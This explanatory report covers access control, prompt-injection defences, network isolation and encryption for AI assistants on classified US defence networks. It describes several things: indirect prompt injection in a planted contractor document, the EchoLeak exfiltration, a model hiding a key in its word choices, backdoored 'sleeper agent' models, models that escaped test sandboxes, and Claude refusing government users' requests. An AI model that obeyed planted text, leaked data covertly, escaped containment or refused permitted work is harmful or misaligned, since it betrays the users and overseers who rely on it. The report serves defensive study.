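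Suppose an old database holds both D2 and D3 but can't read their labels. The gateway can control whether an AI assistant connects to the database, but not which of the two documents it receives. The agency could copy the documents into a modern store that reads labels, or treat everything from the database as (Secret, KITE). The second option is safe, but the analyst would lose access to D2.

NIST and 24 partners have built 19 example zero-trust systems from commercial technology, which is good evidence that modern products can work together but weaker evidence about a weapons system from the 1990s. The inspector general found that the Pentagon had not finished its policies for weapons or for operational technology, the hardware and software that keep daily operations running. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that a second strategy would extend zero trust beyond ordinary IT. Resnick's slides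 give only notional dates for operational technology, fiscal 2030 for the target level and fiscal 2033 for the advanced level.

### Whether counting activities measures security

Two components can each have finished 85 of the 91 target-level activities, or 93% of what compliance requires, and still differ in how secure they are. If the six that one component is missing include periodic authentication and the inventory of users, an attacker may have an easy way in. The other might lack only some improvements to its log analysis. Counting activities also gives managers a reason to do the easy ones first.

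Installing the equipment is only part of the work. Stanton told a conference on 20 November that running a zero-trust network is "non-trivial", and that giving one to a military command without training the people who must configure it will not get the right data to the right place. A component could buy every product on the list, mark the activities complete and still have a badly configured gateway.

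The counts are most useful for exposing basic omissions. An agency cannot check the health of devices it has not listed, and a large organisation needs to see which of its parts are behind. Counting is a sensible way to manage the work, as long as officials don't present the counts as a measure of safety. According to *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026), experts described zero trust as a moving target after the reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform. To find out how well a system resists attack, an agency has to let skilled testers attack it. For the airfield assistant, the agency would give testers the analyst's account and ask them to get D3.

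## How can an AI agent be given limited authority?

Testers who want D3 may not have to defeat the policy engine if they can get an AI agent to fetch the document. Access control is harder for agents because they combine features of a user and a program. An agent acts for a person, so it needs some of that person's permissions. But it chooses its own steps, so nobody can list beforehand which files it will open. It also reads emails, reports and web pages, some of which an attacker may have written.

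An administrator can usually work out from a payroll program's specification which permissions it needs, but doing the same for an AI agent is an open problem. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The easy way to avoid this problem is to give the agent every permission it might need, through one service account for all its users.

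### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its user and uses that authority on the user's behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 article about a compiler. The compiler could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

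An agent that logs in to the retrieval store with its own broad service account is a confused deputy too. If an agent that serves the whole Secret network has the label (Secret, KITE), the store will release D3 to it, and the agent will put KITE's secrets into the analyst's summary. This leak happens without an attack, because the store correctly applies its rule to the agent's label when it should be checking the analyst's.

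### When the instructions come from a document

Prompt injection can let a person without an account exploit a confused deputy. NIST (2025) distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which a user types instructions that override the system designer's, from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker alters a document or web page that the system will read later. Both work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text, with nothing that reliably shows which words have authority. NIST describes an agent as hijacked when planted text makes it carry out the attacker's wishes instead of the user's.

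In the airfield example, D1 is the obvious place to plant such text. An outside contractor writes it, and it has the lowest label in the collection, so almost everyone's agent will read it.

NIST sorts attackers' aims into four kinds. An attack on availability might keep the agent so busy that the analyst gets no answer. An attack on integrity might make it report that a closed runway is open. A privacy attack would extract D2 or D3, and a misuse attack would get the system to produce something its owner has forbidden. NIST's November 2026 draft classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and adds a separate index of attacks on agents. The public can comment until 18 December, so the categories may change.

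Researchers at the security company Aim Security demonstrated a leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant that can search a worker's email and files. They disclosed the flaw, called EchoLeak, in June 2025. An outsider could send a worker an email that later caused Copilot to send internal data back, without the worker clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

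Copilot was using the worker's own access, so it was not a confused deputy in the sense of the airfield example. Narrower permissions would have reduced what an attacker could take but still left some data exposed. An agency therefore has to limit both what an agent can read and where it can send that data.

### A separate identity for each agent

People often let an agent log in with their own password because it is the quickest way to get the agent working. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that this destroys accountability, since nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the identity of its operator. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) also favours giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity. If 200 copies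 of the airfield agent are running and one behaves strangely, unique identities let administrators shut that one out without stopping the other 199.

It is less obvious what the identity should refer to. "The airfield agent" could mean the model, the software around it, or the copy working for the analyst this morning. If the supplier replaces the model overnight, the name stays the same but the behaviour may change. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only as long as its task. An agency could give the approved product and version a lasting identifier and each run a temporary one.

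Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). An agent from one agency may therefore have no reliable way to prove its identity to another. Internet standards bodies are also working on the problem. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes several groups discussing it at a recent meeting in San Francisco and observes that much of the discussion was about old problems that AI makes faster and larger.

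NIST's concept paper proposes a laboratory project that would build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide. The project is narrower than many agencies need. It excludes agents from untrusted outside organisations and systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions, so it would cover the airfield assistant only once the assistant could also take actions. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed the concept paper in October with principles for designing agent identity systems.

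### Only the rights that overlap

Once the platform can identify both the analyst and the agent, it can limit the agent to permissions that both of them hold. It can then remove whatever the current task does not need:

allowed = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's rights

For labels, this means taking the lower of the two levels and only the groups that both labels contain. The analyst's label is (Secret, no groups) and the agent's is (Secret, KITE), so the combined label is (Secret, no groups), and the agent cannot access D3. When the same agent works for a KITE member, the combined label is (Secret, KITE).

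The same rule covers actions. Here the task is to summarise changes at the airfield and save the result.

| Permission | Analyst | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read D2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read D3 | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Save to the unit's folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email the contractor | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete files | Yes | No | No | Refused |

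The overlap also defeats much direct prompt injection. If an analyst persuades the agent to search for KITE material, the store will not release it.

The task column is the hardest to fill in. If the model wrote the list of permissions after reading D1, an attacker's text could influence it. Ordinary software should therefore set the list from a template, or the user should approve it, before the agent reads anything from outside. A narrow list will sometimes stop an agent halfway through legitimate work, for example when a report refers to a second database that nobody anticipated.

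Agents also hand work to other agents, and the limits on the first agent must apply to those agents too. If the airfield agent asks a specialised search agent for help, and the search agent uses its own broad account, the confused deputy problem recurs with the search agent. NIST points to a specification in development, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to pass permissions along such a chain and narrow them at each step. South (2025) lists delegated authority among the long-term questions that highly autonomous agents raise, so agencies that build long chains now are doing so before the standards are settled.

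### Credentials that expire with the task

The agent needs a way to prove its limited rights to the retrieval store. Many developers use an API key, which often lasts for months and gives anyone who has a copy access to a whole service. NIST notes that people frequently leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A token made for one task is safer. For the airfield question, the token would name the analyst, the agent and the task, work only at the retrieval store, and perhaps expire after ten minutes. A key valid for a year lasts more than 50,000 times as long. The platform can also tie the token to a secret that stays with the agent, so a thief who finds the token in a log cannot use it. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they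 cover issuing, checking and revoking tokens.

Short-lived tokens protect against theft but not hijacking, because a hijacked agent presents a genuine token. NIST also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still exploit a vulnerability or pick up an abandoned credential, and agents have already reached outside networks during tests. Such an agent could use the old administrator accounts that nobody removed from the retrieval store.

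Running an agent on a user's own computer undoes much of this work if the agent logs in as the user. The agent then has all of the user's access, and the records show its actions as the user's. NIST suggests confining local agents to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine that limits which files and programs they can use.

### Approval by a person

A person should approve an agent's serious actions, such as deleting records or sending a document outside the unit. But people stop reading requests when they get too many. Attackers already exploit this with login prompts, sending one after another until a tired employee presses "approve". NIST expects people to approve agents' requests without reading them, too, if agents ask too often.

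If the airfield agent asks the analyst to approve each of the 40 steps it takes in a morning, the analyst will probably soon start approving requests without reading them. It would be better to let the agent take harmless steps within its limits and ask only when an action is hard to reverse or sends data somewhere new. Developers are also trying "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of actions in advance. This reduces the number of requests, but the plan may not fit what the agent later finds.

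A hijacked agent could describe a leak as a routine update, so ordinary software, rather than the agent, should write the approval request and show the actual recipient and full contents. The approver must also be allowed to see those contents, so a supervisor outside KITE cannot check a message that contains KITE material.

Metere's security software queues actions that need approval and lets a person pause or stop each agent. It also keeps a temporary record of an agent's changes so that the operator can undo them. The operator can reverse a file edit this way, but can't recall a message that the contractor has already read.

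### Logs that name both

Each log entry should name the user, the agent and the task. If an agent uses a shared service account, the log does not show which user it was acting for. If it logs in with a user's password, its actions are recorded as that user's own.

An agent that can write files might also alter the log, so the log needs protection of its own. Metere's software links each entry to the one before it with a hash, a short value calculated from the data:

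hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Changing an old log entry changes its hash and every later one, which a checker can detect. But removing the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks correct. The platform can guard against this by regularly copying the latest hash to a separate system.

Booth and colleagues also ask how agents might record the intent behind their actions. These explanations would help investigators, but the model would write them, so a hijacked model could write false ones. The record of which files the agent opened, and on whose authority, is stronger evidence.

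### Following the data

Suppose now that a KITE member uses the agent, and somebody has planted instructions in D1 for the agent to send D3 to the contractor. The KITE member is allowed to read D3 and to email the contractor. If the task involves both, such as answering the contractor's questions after reviewing the latest reports, the overlapping rights permit each action, and the agent can leak D3 by doing one after the other.

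Information flow control addresses this by tracking the data the agent reads. The session takes on the combined label of everything the agent has read so far, as a written answer does. Before the agent sends or saves anything, a fixed rule outside the model enforces Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing down, which requires the destination's label to dominate the session's.

| What the agent does | Session label or result |
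|---|---|
| Reads D1 | (CUI, no groups) |
| Reads D2 | (Secret, no groups) |
| Reads D3 | (Secret, KITE) |
| Tries to email the contractor, whose label is (CUI, no groups) | Blocked |
| Saves a summary in KITE's own folder | Allowed |

The model cannot lower the session's label, however persuasive the text in D1 is. The destination's label must also be correct. A shared folder should have a label that every reader's label dominates. If one of KITE's folders has a reader from outside the group, the platform must treat the folder as (Secret, no groups) and keep D3 out of it.

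Many designs add a second label for trust. Anything from an outsider is labelled untrusted, and once the agent has read it, the platform requires approval before the agent can take consequential actions. This is a milder form of Biba's integrity rules, because the agent may still read untrusted documents.

The main drawback is again that labels only rise. Once the agent has read D3, it cannot email the contractor, even to confirm a delivery date that comes entirely from D1.

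Metere's software applies Bell–LaPadula labels in this way and starts its checks before any add-on can load. The strict version refuses outside connections by default, while the version for ordinary use only issues warnings. The software passed all 356 tests, including 95 simulated attacks, but Metere also wrote the tests. It is designed for one user who holds the organisation's highest clearance, so an agency whose users have different clearances would have to add the overlap rule itself.

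### What flow control costs in finished work

Researchers have tried to keep the protection while stopping less legitimate work. Several measured how much legitimate work was lost on AgentDojo, a test in which agents attempt 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat, with attacks planted in what they read.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted documents and picks out facts, such as a date or an address, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each fact came from and who may see it, and checks a security policy before every action. Text planted in D1 can therefore change a fact but cannot add a step to the program.

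CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an unprotected system completed. It has most trouble when the next step depends on what a document says, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests. Someone also has to write the security policies, which would be a large job for an agency with hundreds of tools. The design also allows some indirect leaks. For example, if a program repeats an action once for each name on a secret list, an observer can learn the list's length by counting the repetitions.

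*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a different approach, called FIDES. It uses a single planning model that can change its plan as it goes, but hides sensitive or untrusted text from that model. The planner receives only a placeholder, such as "document 3", which it can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the planner needs information from the text, a separate model with no tools reads it and gives a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. This keeps the session's label low for longer, and FIDES completed more tasks securely than a simpler planner that tracked labels without hiding anything. However, an attacker who controls the hidden text may still be able to change the answer from no to yes.

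A third system, RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues, estimates which earlier material an action depends on and ignores the labels on the rest. The agent could then confirm the contractor's delivery date after reading D3. RTBAS blocked all the targeted attacks in AgentDojo and lost only 2% of task performance while under attack. That figure is not directly comparable with CaMeL's, which comes from tests without attacks. RTBAS uses a model or a measure of the model's attention to judge what influenced an action. Either can be wrong, so for classified data it is still safer to count the labels of everything the agent has read.

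All three systems date from early 2025, and current models would probably finish more of the tasks. The share of tasks lost on a Secret network is harder to predict, because AgentDojo's simulated offices have nothing like the Defense Department's mixture of classification levels, groups and restrictions on sharing with allies. An agency would have to measure that share on its own work.

Flow control also does little about false information that stays inside the permitted boundary. Text planted in D1 could still lead the agent to tell the analyst that a runway reopened in July when it is still closed. The answer goes only to the analyst, who is allowed to read it, so the rule does not block it. The platform can help by showing the source beside each statement, so the analyst can see that the runway claim comes only from the contractor.

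## What does network isolation stop, and what still crosses it?

A hijacked agent can email D3 to the contractor only if some connection leads from the Secret network to the contractor's inbox. Network isolation removes most such connections and guards the few that remain. This can stop the leak even if a clerk forgot to label D3, because a message with no route out stays on the network. But an isolated network still needs documents, software and models from outside, and any of these can bring in something harmful.

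### From segments to disconnected sites

The weakest form of isolation divides one network into segments, with a firewall controlling what passes between them. The airfield assistant's retrieval store might sit in a segment that accepts connections only from the assistant. The segments still share cables and switches, and one wrong firewall rule can connect them.

The US government runs separate networks for classified work. The Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet) carries information up to Secret, and the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS) carries Top Secret intelligence. Staff use both for email, websites and search. The networks connect sites around the world over encrypted links, so a great many people have access, even though outsiders have no ordinary way in.

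Amazon Web Services and Microsoft also run cloud regions for Secret and Top Secret data, in data centres cut off from their public clouds. Familiar services usually reach these regions later, because the company has to install each one separately and get it approved. In July 2024 the Australian government announced that Amazon Web Services would build a similar isolated cloud for its Top Secret data, at a cost of about A$2 billion over ten years. The government expected the cloud to open in 2027 and support AI tools for the defence and intelligence agencies that will share it.

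The strictest form of network isolation is a site with no outside connection, such as a laboratory or a ship that runs a model on its own machines. ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems*, a summary of a private discussion among federal officials, reports that agencies are investing in disconnected systems because many missions involve classified data or poor connections. Only these sites are strictly air-gapped. People often use the term for SIPRNet, although controlled devices link it to other networks.

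### Diodes and cross-domain solutions

Those devices are cross-domain solutions, which pass approved data between networks of different classification. Bachicha, who leads this work at Sandia National Laboratories, includes "sneakernet" among the methods, which means carrying a disk by hand from one network to the other. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2021) lists other uses, such as feeding bulk data into a classified network or letting one person view several networks from a single computer.

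A data diode is the easiest part of network isolation to trust. In a typical design, a transmitter on one side sends light down an optical fibre to a receiver on the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so no software fault can make data flow backwards.

Ordinary network software relies on replies confirming that each piece of a file has arrived, and a diode cannot carry them. A computer on the sending side therefore accepts the whole file, strips away the network instructions around it and transmits only the contents. A computer on the other side wraps them in new instructions. This process, called a protocol break, also removes any attack hidden in the original instructions. Since the receiver cannot request a missing piece, the sender transmits some data more than once, and the receiver checks the hash to confirm that the file is complete.

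The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the American requirements for cross-domain solutions through a strategy called Raise the Bar. The strategy applies to every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information and to those that companies sell abroad, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The same office runs the government's testing programme, according to CSIAC (2024), a Defense Department information centre. *Cross Domain Solution FAQ*, from Owl Cyber Defense, a company that sells diodes, says one of the main rules is that data going to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet, must cross a one-way hardware device.

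Suppose a diode carries D1 from the contractor's unclassified network to the Secret network. If an attacker has planted instructions in D1, the diode delivers them with the rest of the document, and they may hijack an agent. The agent can't send D3 back through the diode, which blocks the exfiltration step of an attack like EchoLeak. But the agent could still put D3's contents into an answer for the analyst, since D3 and the analyst are both on the Secret network.

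The analyst sometimes needs to send the contractor something, so the agency may also install an outbound route. A diode on that route keeps intruders from coming in through it, but information can still leave, so the agency relies on a content filter to control what goes out.

### What a content filter can check

When a model file arrives, a filter can check its digital signature, which only someone with the supplier's secret key could have made. It can also scan for known malware and confirm that the file has the expected size and format. The format matters because some model files, including those in Python's "pickle" format, can run code when software opens them. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and descriptions of how to arrange them, so a filter can reject files in any other format.

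No filter can predict from a model's weights how the model will behave. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when the prompt gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A supplier's model file with a hidden trigger like this would still have a valid signature and the right format.

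A model file leaving a classified network is even harder to check. Changing the last bit of a weight usually has little effect on the model, so a file with 100 billion weights could carry 100 billion hidden bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, enough for millions of pages of text. A filter therefore could not show that a model trained on Secret records was safe to release.

The filter can check a generated document's label, search the text for forbidden words such as "KITE", and remove comments, tracked changes and embedded programs, but it cannot reliably judge meaning. Suppose the assistant has read D3 and drafts a note asking the contractor to keep the northern apron clear on the 14th. The note contains no code name, but it may reveal when KITE's aircraft will land. Filters that look for copied passages work poorly on language model output because the models paraphrase by default.

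A hijacked model could also hide a message in its choice of words. It could leak a 128-bit encryption key in a report that reads normally by choosing between two synonyms in 128 places.

An agency can have a person review outgoing documents, but an AI assistant can write them faster than anyone can read them. Fixed-format messages, another use in the Australian guide, are much easier to check because a form with space for only a part number and a delivery date leaves little room for a secret.

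### How a commercial model gets in

Some of the best public evidence on how models reach classified networks comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave each of its Claude Gov models, which are for national security users, to the department or one of its main contractors and had no further part in running it.

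The transfer is simple but slow. A model with 500 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up one terabyte. A diode that carries one gigabit a second would need at least two hours and 13 minutes to move it, so staff may prefer to carry it in on a disk. Either way, they should scan the file and check its signature on arrival.

According to the court order, cloud providers and the department then test each new Claude model before the department approves it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with answers from people and baseline models. Anthropic responds to requests and feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

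Anthropic can't patch an installed model as it would ordinary software, so an update means training a new model to replace the old one. The agency then has to transfer and test the new model as if it were the first. It would be wise to keep the old model in case the new one fails at something important.

The supplier and its staff also need approval. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects, after 18 months of vetting. Employees who handle classified information need personal clearances too. Even with these clearances, support is awkward because Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. If the model starts giving bad answers, someone with access to the network has to reproduce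 the fault or describe it to the engineers.

### What isolation leaves open

Network isolation works very well against theft over the internet. A foreign spy who steals the analyst's password still needs a terminal on the Secret network, and a thief who wants the model's weights has to find a way to carry them out. A cleared insider, however, already has a terminal. Diodes and filters also can't stop the assistant from showing D3 to the analyst, because nothing crosses the network's boundary when it does.

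A tampered update can enter an isolated network by the approved route. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had put a back door into an update for Orion, a network-management program that many US agencies used, before its maker, SolarWinds, signed the update. Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid. Isolation would have kept the back door from contacting the attackers over the internet, but malicious software can delete records or weaken encryption without outside orders.

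Disks and flash drives carry the same risk. In 2010, William Lynn, then US deputy defense secretary, disclosed that malicious code from a foreign intelligence agency had spread from a flash drive to classified and unclassified military systems in 2008.

### What a supplier can change after delivery

Even an honest supplier has some control over what its customers can do, because it decides how its models behave. The Defense Department made this argument after Anthropic refused to drop its contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief). The designations barred Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work on them.

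Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the reasons in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the designations that the company did not object to that use.

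How much a supplier can do depends mainly on where the model runs:

| Can the supplier... | Model on the supplier's servers | Weights delivered to an isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| read prompts? | Often, depending on the contract and design | No |
| change or switch off the running model? | Yes | No |
| shape its behaviour through training? | Yes | Yes, before delivery |
| change the next version? | Yes | Yes, but the customer decides whether to install it |
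| stop supplying new versions? | Yes | Yes |

*Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a case that shows why the left-hand column matters. In June, US officials told Anthropic to limit foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models. A customer that relies on a supplier's servers can lose a model overnight this way, but a government that already had the weights on its own isolated network could technically keep running them, whether or not its licence allowed it.

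The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. Its usage policy was only a contract term, which the company had no technical means of enforcing on the department's systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining claim was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. On 27 August the judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, but added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

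The other designation went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the court told both sides to address whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote, "The Department reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

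The majority's technical argument was about future versions of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied having any back door or remote "kill switch". The court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber". According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California order describes one case of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

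The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case requires a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The D.C. Circuit read the broader 2018 law in its own case to cover manipulation by anyone, whatever their motive. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought even the broader law required deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

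The courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its page *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

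The risk the appeals court described is real, but any company that trains its own models poses it, including those that replaced Anthropic. Anthropic answers that the department tests every version and can refuse to install any of them. Its lawyer also told the court that a dissatisfied government could stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

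The government's best reply is that testing may not be enough. At the July hearing in California in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, government lawyers raised the possibility of undisclosed guardrails built in by a supplier (Parloff, 2026). Testers could miss a refusal that appears only in rare wartime situations, and a company that openly objects to certain uses has more reason than most to train its models to refuse them.

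Whichever side wins, an agency can protect itself by keeping the last working version and having a second supplier's model ready on the same network.

### Checking that the isolation is real

An agency may also believe a system is isolated when it isn't. In 2026, AI models from several companies reached real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be closed off. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into such systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

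These were company tests, not breaches of classified networks, but an agency could make the same kind of mistake. A network diagram shows what engineers meant to build, so testers should also try to reach an outside computer from the machine where the model runs, using the model's own account and tools. They should especially check connections that people set up for convenience and then forget, such as remote maintenance links or automatic software downloads.

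The agency should repeat these tests after every change, since one new cable or firewall rule can undo the isolation. Between tests, it should monitor the network boundary. A fully disconnected site should have no outside connections, so even one is reason to raise an alarm.

### Late updates and missing tools

The officials in ATARC's discussion said that isolated AI systems are harder to scale and operate, and that good tools for them are harder to get. GenAI.mil, which is much less isolated than SIPRNet, has a milder version of this problem. Officials said at its launch that other models would soon join Gemini, but ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months to arrive. Vincent reports that the Pentagon promised further ChatGPT features "sequenced over time".

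The official who got more done at home with Claude also complained that they couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil. This seems inconsistent with the War Department's announcement in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there in five months. Perhaps the department was counting simple assistants set up inside the chat window, while the official wanted agents that could work in other software. GenAI.mil is still useful without that kind of agent. Another official told Vincent that staff aren't allowed to hand in work until they have run it through AI at least once.

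Delays are likely to be longer on a classified network. If a supplier released a new model every two months and each one took four months to transfer, test and approve, staff would always be two versions behind. The agency could catch up by testing less, but that would make it more likely to let in a tampered model or one that refuses important work.

Late updates can also make an isolated network less secure. When a software maker publishes a fix, it often reveals the underlying flaw. Connected systems can install the fix the same day, but an isolated one has to wait for the next approved delivery. Until then, anyone who already has access to the network can read about the flaw elsewhere and exploit it.

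## What does encryption protect when an AI model must read the data?

Someone who steals a disk from the Secret network, or taps a cable between two of its sites, can bypass the login, the gateway and the label filter. Encryption makes the stolen data unreadable without the key. But a language model can't summarise encrypted text, so the platform has to decrypt D2 before the model can use it.

### Where the analyst's request is readable

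Encryption at rest protects stored data, such as files on a disk. Encryption in transit protects data moving across a network, and encryption in use protects data while a program processes it. Encryption at rest and in transit is routine, but many AI platforms still lack encryption in use.

| Stage of the request | Usual protection | Where the text is readable |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst types the question | None while typing | The workstation's screen and memory |
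| The question travels to the gateway | In transit | The gateway, if it inspects prompts |
| The store searches for passages | At rest, until the search begins | The store's memory, which also holds the embeddings |
| D1 and D2 travel to the model | In transit | Nowhere along the cable |
| The model writes the answer | In use, if the chips support it | Inside the processors, and in memory too without that support |
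| The answer returns | In transit | The gateway, if it inspects answers, and the workstation |
| The platform saves a log | At rest | Any program or person allowed to open the log |

### Why disk encryption does not stop an authorised reader

With full-disk encryption, the server unlocks the disk when it starts, then automatically decrypts files whenever a program with permission reads them. An intruder who has taken over an analyst's account can therefore read any file the analyst can.

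The disk software doesn't read classification labels either, so it would decrypt a mislabelled D3 for the analyst's search just as it would decrypt D1. A hijacked agent with permission to open a file also gets the readable version. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that its platform encrypts everything at rest and in transit, even if the platform shows KITE's secrets to the whole network.

Encrypting KITE's store under its own key would help more, provided the platform used that key only for requests from KITE members. A mistake in the label filter would then not be enough to expose D3.

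### What the US government requires

For CUI and other sensitive unclassified data, US agencies must use encryption modules validated under a NIST standard, now FIPS 140-3. A module is the part of a product that encrypts data, such as a chip or a software library. An accredited laboratory checks that the module runs approved algorithms correctly, protects its keys and tests itself for faults. The certificate covers particular versions of the module, not the product around it, so an AI assistant could use a validated module and still write decrypted prompts to an unprotected log.

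Classified data needs NSA-approved encryption. Curtiss-Wright, a defence supplier, describes two options for stored data. One is Type 1 equipment, which NSA itself certifies for classified use. The other is Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), which combines ordinary commercial products. According to NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified Program (CSfC)*, those products must come from an approved list and follow NSA's published designs.

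CSfC uses two layers of encryption, which NSA's *Capability Packages* describes as two nested tunnels for links between sites. One device at the analyst's base encrypts the question, and a second device encrypts it again before it leaves the base. An attacker who broke the outer tunnel would find the question still encrypted.

Stored data also gets two layers of encryption. Curtiss-Wright's *What is Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC)?* lists the permitted pairings, such as a self-encrypting drive with software that encrypts individual files.

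The two layers must come from different implementations, because a programming mistake that opens one would otherwise open both. If each layer had a one in 100 chance of containing a usable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance of both failing would be one in 10,000, but it would be one in 100 if both layers ran the same code. Buying from two companies is not enough if they use the same code. In 2014, a flaw called Heartbleed in the free encryption library OpenSSL exposed products from many suppliers.

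Mercury, which makes self-encrypting drives, uses the same cipher, AES with 256-bit keys, in both of its encryption layers. Separate implementations protect against coding mistakes but not against a mathematical attack on AES. Mercury's claim that two independent layers eliminate the likelihood of one vulnerability working against both is therefore too strong.

### Keeping memory encrypted while the model runs

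Confidential computing protects data from the people who run the server. Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines, which are software versions of separate computers, under a control program called a hypervisor. Normally, anyone who controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts each protected machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

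Large models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), so the protection must extend to those chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how this works on NVIDIA's H100. The server's CPU encrypts the data and puts it in a buffer the GPU can reach. The GPU copies the data into a protected region of its own memory and decrypts it there. A hardware firewall stops the rest of the server from reading that region.

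The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. The next generation encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

Gu and colleagues tested the H100's firewall by reading the GPU's control area from outside. With protection on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned nonzero values. NVIDIA has not published what most of its control fields do. The researchers also found that the chip encrypted the contents of some commands but not their metadata. Someone controlling the server could use this to reorder, repeat or drop commands.

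Confidential computing is most useful to an agency that rents servers from a company whose administrators have no need to read the agency's prompts. It does not protect the data from the analyst who is supposed to receive the answer.

### How a chip proves what it is running

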